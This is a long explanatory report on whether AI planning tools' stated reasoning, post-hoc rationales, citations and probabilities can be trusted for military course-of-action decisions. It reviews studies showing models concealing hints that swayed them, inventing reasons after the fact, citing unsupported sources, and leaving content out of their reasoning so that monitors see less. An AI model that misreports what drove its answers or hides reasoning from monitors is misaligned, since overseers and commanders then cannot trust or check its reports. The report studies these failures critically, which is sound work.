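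A staff should probably read this silence as leaving the ordinary requirements in place. NATO doctrine calls for a rationale for the recommended COA and makes no exception for AI-generated COAs. But under the same doctrine, commanders and staffs are to resolve, as quickly as possible, any process steps or feedback loops that slow planning down. An officer who wants an hour to search the planning file for missing facts may have to explain why his check isn't such a step.

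The three captains argue that FM 5-0, the US Army's planning manual, will eventually need a chapter on AI in staff work, and that the Army shouldn't wait a decade to write it. In the meantime, they want brigades to keep a single authoritative set of data and use version control for their products. These measures would mostly help staffs give commanders sound reasons. Version control would also help with one requirement about process, because it would show whether anyone changed the criteria after the scores came in.

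### The reasonable commander

When a COA includes an attack, the commander also has to satisfy the law of armed conflict. Courts judge such decisions on what the commander knew or could reasonably have known at the time. A well-known source for this standard is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The destruction turned out to be unnecessary. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because the facts as they appeared to him could justify an honest belief that the destruction was urgent.

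Some questions require more than honest belief. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged proportionality by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must also do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one and take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. NATO's planning doctrine calls legal advice a key part of planning.

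Suppose the tool's plan for the slow route includes shelling a farm beside the bridge, and the tool gives no explanation. The commander could still lawfully approve the attack if he had good grounds of his own, such as drone video showing an enemy mortar team in the yard and no sign of civilians. The law doesn't require him to know why the tool picked the farm. In this respect the legal test fits the sound-reasons view.

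If the commander has only the recommendation, his position is much weaker. A tool's good record on similar targets gives him some information, but if a drone is overhead and the attack is two hours away, he can feasibly look at the farm, and a reasonable commander would. A fluent explanation from the tool wouldn't change this, because the sentence "The farm is unoccupied" comes from the same system as the recommendation, and reading it doesn't verify the target.

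The commander could also be faulted for ignoring information that the tool left out. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it said that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information "reasonably available" to them from all sources. If a patrol reported a family at the farm that morning, and the report was in the planning file, a court might well find that the information was available to the commander even though the tool's summary omitted it. His defence would be stronger if an officer had searched the file for reports about the farm before the guns fired.

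## Does a model's chain of thought show what drove its answer?

The chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer may not be a faithful account of what led to its recommendation, though it is the obvious place to look for one. The model might have reached the answer in some other way and produced reasoning to fit it.

Nobody can yet read the full cause of an answer from a large model's internal calculations, so researchers mostly test whether the answer changes when they add a cue, reverse the question or delete part of the reasoning. Two papers from 2023 started much of this work. Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, while Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

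### The hint test

The hint test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer changes from B to C, since only there did the hint clearly matter.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

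The score is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. The stray remark that the commander likes the slow route is a similar hint, but nobody has run the model without it.

Turpin and colleagues used subtler cues. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question too. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models justified their wrong answers in detail without ever mentioning the pattern.

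Those models came before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, using questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an officer shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning shows what drove the answer.

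Training a model to reason seems to make its chain of thought a better guide to what drove its answer. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3, which isn't a reasoning model.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated Chen's test on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29 per cent of the hinted runs. The share of these cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

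Two kinds of hint were acknowledged least often in the reasoning: sycophancy hints (53.9 per cent), which appeal to somebody's opinion, and consistency hints (35.5 per cent), which present an answer as one the model has already given. A planning file can easily contain both, such as the commander's known views and an earlier draft plan.

Young also searched for keywords that referred to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An officer who reads only the recommendation would miss most of these mentions of the hint. The exact rates depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

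*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested the model on 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6 per cent of the time but mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. The helpful hints still affected the model, which rechecked its answers less often when given one. A remark about the commander's preference might well work like a helpful hint, since it looks like useful guidance and gives the model no reason to object.

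A larger experiment in January 2026 covered 11 leading models and over 9,000 cases. The reasoning almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, although the models acknowledged them when researchers asked directly. Telling the models that someone was watching made no difference. Instructing them to report hints worked, but they also reported hints that didn't exist and gave less accurate answers. The models followed hints about the user's preferences most often and reported them least.

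These results make silence weak evidence. Let *h* be the chance that a particular cue changed the answer, and *m* the chance that the reasoning mentions the cue if it did. Suppose also that the reasoning never blames a cue that made no difference. If an officer reads the reasoning and finds no mention of the cue, the chance that it changed the answer is still

*h*(1 − *m*) / (*h*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *h*)

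With *h* at 29 per cent, as in Young's experiment, and *m* at 25 per cent, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result is 23 per cent, so reading the reasoning has barely reduced the risk. With *m* at 90 per cent, the result is 4 per cent, which is reassuring. A staff that has never tested its own tool doesn't know which figure applies.

### Asking the question both ways

Planted hints are artificial, so a planner could fairly ask whether the problem disappears without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. In separate conversations, they asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They removed pairs in which the same answer could be right both times, so a model that answered Yes to both had contradicted itself.

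Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and its reasoning included the fact that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, the reasoning didn't mention the hemispheres and instead included the claim that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

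Each argument looks passable on its own. A planning tool with a similar bias towards answering Yes could recommend the slow route to one officer because it saves vehicles, and the fast route to another because it saves time.

The researchers ran 4,834 pairs of questions on 15 models, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
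- The model leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points on that type of question.
- The version with the lower accuracy was the one where this lean led to the wrong answer.

In the river example, accuracy was 99 per cent on one version and 37 per cent on the other, a gap of 62 points.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
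| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two question pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of their pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates could come entirely from ambiguous questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate went up slightly when it was allowed to think for much longer. It had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the shorter limit, but more often invented reasons for a Yes or a No under the longer one. A tool that must always recommend something could also invent reasons for its recommendations.

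Some contradictions may arise because rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts, in which case its written reasoning could be faithful even though its answers conflict. But in a median of 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers also found signs of the bias inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They call this evidence preliminary, which seems fair.

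Their second experiment used hard problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. One problem is to find the whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1. The final answer was right, but the model had done no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid.

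This fault is easier to catch than a hidden hint because it is visible in the text. If a tool's output refers to a careful analysis of both routes but its reasoning discusses only one, an officer can see the gap without running an experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore consider written reasoning more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

### Deleting a step

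Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the model had used the text, damaging it should have made the answer worse. They found that how much the answer depended on the text varied a great deal from task to task.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, took a finer approach with 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. The share of deletions that changed the answer is the necessity of the steps. They also gave the model each sentence on its own, and the share that were enough to recover the answer is the sufficiency. Their score combines the two:

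score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent, for a score of 0.87. Claude Opus 4.6-R had a necessity of 14.8 per cent and a sufficiency of 91.4 per cent, for a score of 0.01. On 486 medical questions, removing a step from Claude's chain of thought changed its answer less than 2 per cent of the time. A doctor might delete the sentence saying that a patient's blood count pointed to a diagnosis and still get the same diagnosis.

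The figures for o4-mini were between 74 and 88 per cent on five of the six tasks, but 24 per cent on the medical one, where it answered every question correctly. The gap on the medical task is therefore 24 against under 2 per cent, which is smaller than the gap between the headline figures. OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so the researchers presumably tested steps that o4-mini wrote in its reply.

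Basu and Chakraborty attribute the steps' influence on the answer to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. That explanation is weakly supported, because Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed whether it trained the model's reasoning mode this way. Basu and Chakraborty inferred that it hadn't from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

Better instructions, which a staff might hope would fix the problem, made little difference. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more about the importance of its steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

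### What do the tests measure?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the reversed questions and one of the worst on hints, so the two tests can't be measuring the same thing. The results for DeepSeek R1 are just as scattered:

| Test | Result for DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|
| Hints in exam questions (Chen and colleagues) | Reasoning acknowledged 39% |
| Hints (Chua and Evans) | Reasoning mentioned 59% |
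| Harmful hints in puzzles (Cornish and Rogers) | Reasoning acknowledged 94.6% |
| Helpful hints in puzzles (Cornish and Rogers) | Reasoning mentioned under 2% |
| Reversed questions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 0.37% of pairs unfaithful |
| Deleted steps, film reviews (Basu and Chakraborty, smaller versions of R1) | 36–40% of deletions changed the answer |
| Deleted steps, mathematics (Basu and Chakraborty, smaller versions of R1) | 91–93% of deletions changed the answer |

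If a vendor told a headquarters that its model's reasoning was "90 per cent faithful", the headquarters could conclude very little from that figure without knowing the test, the task and the type of cue used.

The deletion test is weak when an answer has more than one support. Suppose an officer prefers the slow route because of ambushes, the state of the trucks and the need to keep vehicles for the next phase. He might still choose it without the risk of ambush, but that would not mean the risk had played no part in his thinking. Barez and colleagues give a similar example for a model. It can get the square root of 144 by remembering that 12 × 12 is 144, by calculating it or by recalling similar problems, so deleting one written step may not change its answer.

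In Basu and Chakraborty's data, the model Kimi-K2.5 got 2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems right without written reasoning and 96 per cent right with it. Yet deleting a single step of the reasoning changed the answer only about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers call this "scaffolding" and advise trusting such a model's answers but not its explanations. That may be too harsh, since the answer could stay the same simply because the model can fill in the missing step.

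*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) tested whether changing one step in a model's reasoning changes the next. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, added three-digit numbers step by step. For 111 + 435, its reasoning might include "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the next number became 641. On average, the next number changed to match such an edit 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it gave the altered number about half the time and the original number the other half.

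A further experiment suggests why the model often appeared to ignore its own working. The researchers forced the model to keep the attention pattern it used on unedited problems, which sets how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next. For one step they studied closely, the altered number carried through 73.3 per cent of the time, against 21.1 per cent when the model was free to adjust its attention. So the model probably relies on that step in ordinary use, but switches to another route when the text is altered. A deletion test could therefore make faithful reasoning look unfaithful. The experiment used one small model doing arithmetic, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to other tasks.

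METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized the hint test in August 2025, arguing that reasoning can be highly informative even when such tests count it as unfaithful. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it needs to write little down. If using the hint takes complicated reasoning, the model needs to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reading a model's reasoning as an imperfect but promising way to catch a model that intends to misbehave.

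METR's point applies well to long calculations. If a model plans a convoy's refuelling stops in writing, the text will probably show a wrong fuel figure. The point helps much less with the remark about the commander's preference. That kind of cue would trouble a commander most but shows least in the text, because a model can lean towards the slow route without any working.

Barez and colleagues propose treating the chain of thought as communication that an expert can follow, question and correct. They want people to keep using it that way, but they want causal checks before anyone relies on it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The basic check is to omit or reword the steps that look critical and see whether the answer changes. Someone with more access could train a second model to recognise reasoning that didn't drive the answer, or alter the original model's internal activity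 directly. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded step may be unlike anything the model normally encounters and so produce odd behaviour, which is close to what the Brown researchers found.

They also set a demanding standard: a good justification has to be logically sound, affect the conclusion, and include every relevant cause. A tool that gives six true facts in favour of the slow route might meet the first two requirements and fail the third. A causal check on the six facts wouldn't reveal the omission, because it tests only what the model wrote. Finding the missing cause requires changing the planning file.

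### Models are writing less of their reasoning down

METR's reply depends on how much a model can do without writing anything, and that amount is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their design have the same effect. Later training can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

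The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) says that models can now solve harder problems without written working. They are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

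The change was already visible in September in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the institute had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", The Stack reported. OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this wasn't intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers found that the model had already passed the level they had forecast for 2028.

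This weakens a staff's best argument for trusting the text. A year or two ago, an officer could assume that a model comparing two routes over several phases had to write out much of its reasoning. A current model may do more of the comparison internally and write down only a few lines, which could be entirely accurate and still leave out most of the reasoning.

Developers may be able to train models to give more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less useful, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models that hadn't had that problem. However, reasoning that helps a reader predict the answer can still omit a cause. For example, a reader who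 sees "The slow route saves vehicles" can predict that the model will recommend the slow route, whether or not the reasoning mentions the commander's remark.

### What the user actually sees

Most of these experiments examined the model's written reasoning, which an officer using a commercial product may never see. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of that reasoning companies made available, according to their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models gave users summaries of the reasoning, not the raw text. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default. Google let users view the thinking in one of its developer consoles.

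A summary of the reasoning can lose more information. If the reasoning mentions a decisive cue 39 per cent of the time and the summary keeps 70 per cent of those mentions, the user learns of the cue in about 27 per cent of cases. (The 70 per cent is invented, and none of these studies measures it.) Summaries can also be missing. According to Astra's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing during AISI's long cyber tests.

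A military contract might give a headquarters more access to a model's reasoning than an ordinary customer has, and a headquarters that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could keep the full text. But a planning tool built on the model might still show only a short paragraph headed "Rationale", which could be an excerpt from the reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written after the answer. The evidence on the chain of thought applies directly only to an excerpt.

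### From quiz questions to plans

No model in these experiments planned a military operation, so the results don't show how often a model's stated reasoning about COAs is unfaithful. The Air Force and COA-GPT trials don't show this either, because they scored only the plans.

The problem is worse for a plan than for a quiz, because researchers know which hint they planted in a quiz, while a planning file may contain hundreds of things that could sway a model and nobody has a list of them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) comes closer to this situation by changing details in more natural prompts to see what affects the answer. It found many cases in which the reasoning did not mention important parts of the decision. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did no better at predicting such behaviour than reading the transcript.

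A quiz question has one right answer, so researchers can reverse the question and see whether the model contradicts itself. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect where several answers are defensible. If a tool recommends the slow route today and the fast one tomorrow, it may be rationalising, or the two routes may be nearly equal in merit.

The risk of misleading reasoning also grows with the number of COAs generated. If one COA in 100 comes with seriously misleading reasoning, a tool that generates 50 has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of producing at least one such COA. The misleading one may also be the most persuasive of the 50, and so the most likely to reach the commander.

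Other differences could make the chain of thought more reliable in planning. Planning usually takes more working than a quiz question, so more of the process may still appear in the text. It also involves conflicting considerations. When Basu and Chakraborty gave Claude Opus invented film reviews with a single clear cue, deleting a step of its reasoning changed the answer 3 per cent of the time. When the reviews had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figure rose to 35 per cent. Choosing between three hours and three vehicles is more like the second kind of review, though even with those reviews about two-thirds of the deletions left the answer unchanged.

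A staff college could run the hint test on planning with current tools. These tools can give different COAs from the same inputs, so one changed recommendation would prove little, and instructors would need to run each version of the file many times. Suppose the tool recommends the slow route in 15 of 50 runs without the commander's remark and in 40 of 50 with it. The remark then accounts for roughly 25 of those 40 recommendations. If the remark appears in the reasoning for only five of the 40, the deciding factor is missing from the reasoning about 20 times.

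## Can a model explain, cite and state its confidence reliably after it has answered?

When a commander asks a planning tool "Why this one?" about a course of action, the tool's answer is a post-hoc rationale. In a decision briefing, its reasons can end up in the selection rationale, its citations in the source list, and its percentages in the statement of likelihood. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a staff that finds the citations accurate has learned very little about whether the reasons are reliable.

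### Asking a model for its reasons

A variant of the hint test works for post-hoc rationales. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, before the answer, as though the model had written it. The reason for rejecting Einstein was hatred of humans in an extreme version, and pseudoscientific groups' exploitation of his name in a plausible one. With either kind of sentence, the model usually left the expected name off the list, so the inserted reason clearly affected the answer. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the name out.

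| Model | Admitted an extreme reason | Admitted a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The experiment produced 30,000 replies, half of them after extreme hints. Over 90 per cent of those left out the planted reason. The models mostly gave unrelated reasons instead, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

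The set-up may have encouraged some of this. In the sample conversations, the standing instructions described the model's reasoning as private and hidden from the user. DeepSeek R1 then wrote in its reasoning that the user "must never know". A planning tool doesn't need such an instruction. The scoring was also strict, since a reply counted as an admission only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

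The number of replies Hao and colleagues report also does not match their described method. They describe asking the follow-up question only when the name was missing, but they report a reply for all 30,000 runs. If they asked every time, some replies came from models that had kept the name and had nothing to admit. DeepSeek R1 kept it in 44 per cent of runs with plausible hints, so its admission rate in the other runs could be as high as 63 per cent. With extreme hints, the same correction raises its rate only to about 7 per cent, so the main finding still holds.

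Where the hint appears seems to matter too. In a case study, DeepSeek R1 listed important American presidents after an extreme hint against Abraham Lincoln. When the hint was in the user's message, its explanation was that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. When the hint was in the standing instructions or the model's own reasoning, it gave made-up historical criteria. The case covers only one question and one model, but a planning tool may well be more likely to disclose a remark in an officer's request than a preference its supplier wrote into the standing instructions.

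An officer who asks why the tool selected a course of action gets an argument he can check, but no evidence that the argument determined the tool's choice. If the argument is that a slow route saves vehicles, he can brief that claim once he has checked the loss estimates, but he shouldn't brief that the tool chose the route for that reason.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how facts already in a question influenced a model's answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

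To do this on a larger scale, they had a second model change or remove one fact at a time. They measured how much the answers changed and how often the explanations implied that the fact had mattered. Their score is the correlation between these two measures. A score near 1 means the explanations most often mention the facts that most influenced the answers, and a score near 0 means how often a fact is mentioned does little to predict its influence.

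On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is too wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) to rank the models reliably. The models are also old, and they wrote their explanations along with their answers, not in reply to a later question.

One case shows what a low score can mean. Claude had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect. A rationale for the slow route could likewise emphasize ambushes when the ammunition figure had mostly determined the choice.

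### Asking what would change the answer

"What would change your mind?" is easier to test than "Why?", because someone can make the change and see what happens. The counterfactual test works like this:

1. The tool recommends the slow route.
2. An officer asks for the smallest change that would make it recommend the fast one.
3. The tool replies, for example, that it would switch if the unit at the far end had seven hours of ammunition.
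4. The officer puts seven hours into the planning file and asks for a recommendation in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the tool.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, could identify changes to an input that would reverse their own predictions. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models gave one that worked 97 per cent of the time on average. When asked for the smallest such change, their changes worked 36 per cent of the time, mostly because they were too small.

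Even the 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In a similar task about house prices, o3 had to say what would push a house above $1.5 million. In 46 per cent of cases it chose the most floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and floor space that the data allowed. Such a house would be expensive, but the answer doesn't show the point at which the model's estimate passes $1.5 million.

A planning tool could fail in two ways when asked what would change its recommendation. It might say that it would recommend the fast route if the unit had one hour of ammunition left, which is probably true but doesn't help an officer who wants to know when to reopen the decision. Or it might say that it would switch at eight and a half hours, but still recommend the slow route when the officer enters that figure.

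Better wording is unlikely to fix this. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 versions of each request on one model and got much the same results. More capable models did no better overall, although all seven models tested are now well behind the best. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a measure of whether the model changes the evidence that people had marked as important. A tool that truthfully said it would switch routes without the commander's remark would be faithful, but it would do badly on this measure if people had not marked the remark as important.

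An officer can also find the switching point by rerunning the tool with different amounts of ammunition, rather than relying on the tool to report it. If the point lies between four and 12 hours of ammunition, four reruns that each halve the range will place it within half an hour, provided the tool's output is consistent. The officer could then record that figure in the selection rationale as a test result.

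### Can a model observe its own workings?

Post-hoc rationales would deserve more trust if models could inspect their own internal processes. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for this ability mixed. As positive evidence, it describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Their results suggest that the model had some information about itself that an observer couldn't get from its behaviour.

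*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. Researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activity, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed at once and named the right concept. It also described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers think may be an embellishment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints a version of the test in which researchers tell the model that half the trials will contain an injected thought.

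Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. In their tests, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal activity from changes to their input text, so they may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple programs that saw only the input did just as well.

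*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable, but it sets strict conditions for a genuine report. Suppose a tool writes, "I chose the slow route because of the ammunition." This is a genuine report only if the ammunition affected the choice and the tool would have written something different if it hadn't. The tool must also not have worked out the reason by rereading its own plan, as an onlooker might, and the report must draw on an internal representation of the tool's own state.

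None of these experiments tested whether a model can identify which of 40 facts decided a plan. Noticing one strong concept after being warned to expect it is much easier. So a staff has no good reason yet to accept a tool's rationale for selecting a plan on the ground that the tool can identify what determined its choice.

### Citations

Many planning tools would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a model, which writes an answer and cites them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence that cites it, and faithful if the model's answer depended on the passage.

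*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that citations added after a model has written its answer create a "misleading facade of credibility". Its example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model that learned the answer in training can write "Berlin" and then look for a document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. The model could also cite a document that merely mentions Berlin, and that citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

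For the source list in a briefing, correctness matters more than faithfulness. If the tool writes that the bridge will bear loaded trucks and cites an engineers' report that says so, the commander has what he needs, even if the tool took the claim from last month's order. Faithfulness matters when a source changes. If the engineers withdrew their report, the staff would expect the claim to be gone when they reran the tool, but the tool might repeat it and cite something else.

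Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily they could change which source a model cites. A model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

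This happened for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on one based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. All four models are small, so larger ones may do better.

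These percentages measure how often a planted phrase moved a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. But military documents often contain such phrases without anyone planting them, because a brigade order repeats wording from the division's order and annexes repeat the brigade order. A tool that matches words could easily cite an annex that copied a claim instead of the report that established it.

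A model's citations can also be wrong. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from the web. For the 11 models from the leading companies, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group. An officer who only opens each link and checks that it is on the right subject would miss most of these errors.

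Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 made the citations worse. The share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A tool that says it reviewed 150 documents may therefore have a less reliable source list than one that read two.

The method probably understates the models' performance somewhat. The judge was a language model, and it counted uncertain cases as failures. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been intended to support. On a different benchmark, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On another, the best system scored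 only 65 per cent for citation quality.

Citations that are 94 per cent accurate still need a lot of checking. If a briefing has 20 citations and each has an independent 94 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.94²⁰, or about 29 per cent. If each has a 77 per cent chance, it is about half of one per cent.

These tests used public web pages. A planning file of short, graded reports might be easier to cite, but citing could be harder if several agents share the work. The agent that wrote the staff college's briefing never saw the scenario documents, so any citation it gave must have come from another agent's summary.

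### Stated probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Of 100 judgments that a model rates 70 per cent likely, about 70 should prove true. If only 55 do, the model is overconfident at that level.

Poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision. In the river example, the reserve should go north only if the chance of a northern attack is above two-thirds. A model's estimate of 70 per cent would favour sending it there. But if the events the model rates at 70 per cent happen only 60 per cent of the time, the reserve should go south.

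Calibration takes many judgments to measure. A perfectly calibrated model that makes 100 judgments at 70 per cent confidence could get anywhere from 61 to 79 right by chance. With ten judgments, the range is four to nine, so a brigade that checked only ten would learn almost nothing. The brigade's own actions can also change what the enemy does. If the brigade moves its reserve north and the enemy then attacks in the south, nobody can tell whether the original forecast was bad.

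Good calibration isn't enough. If the enemy has attacked in the north in 70 per cent of past operations, a model that always gives a 70 per cent chance of a northern attack may be well calibrated, but its estimate can't help the commander judge whether today is different.

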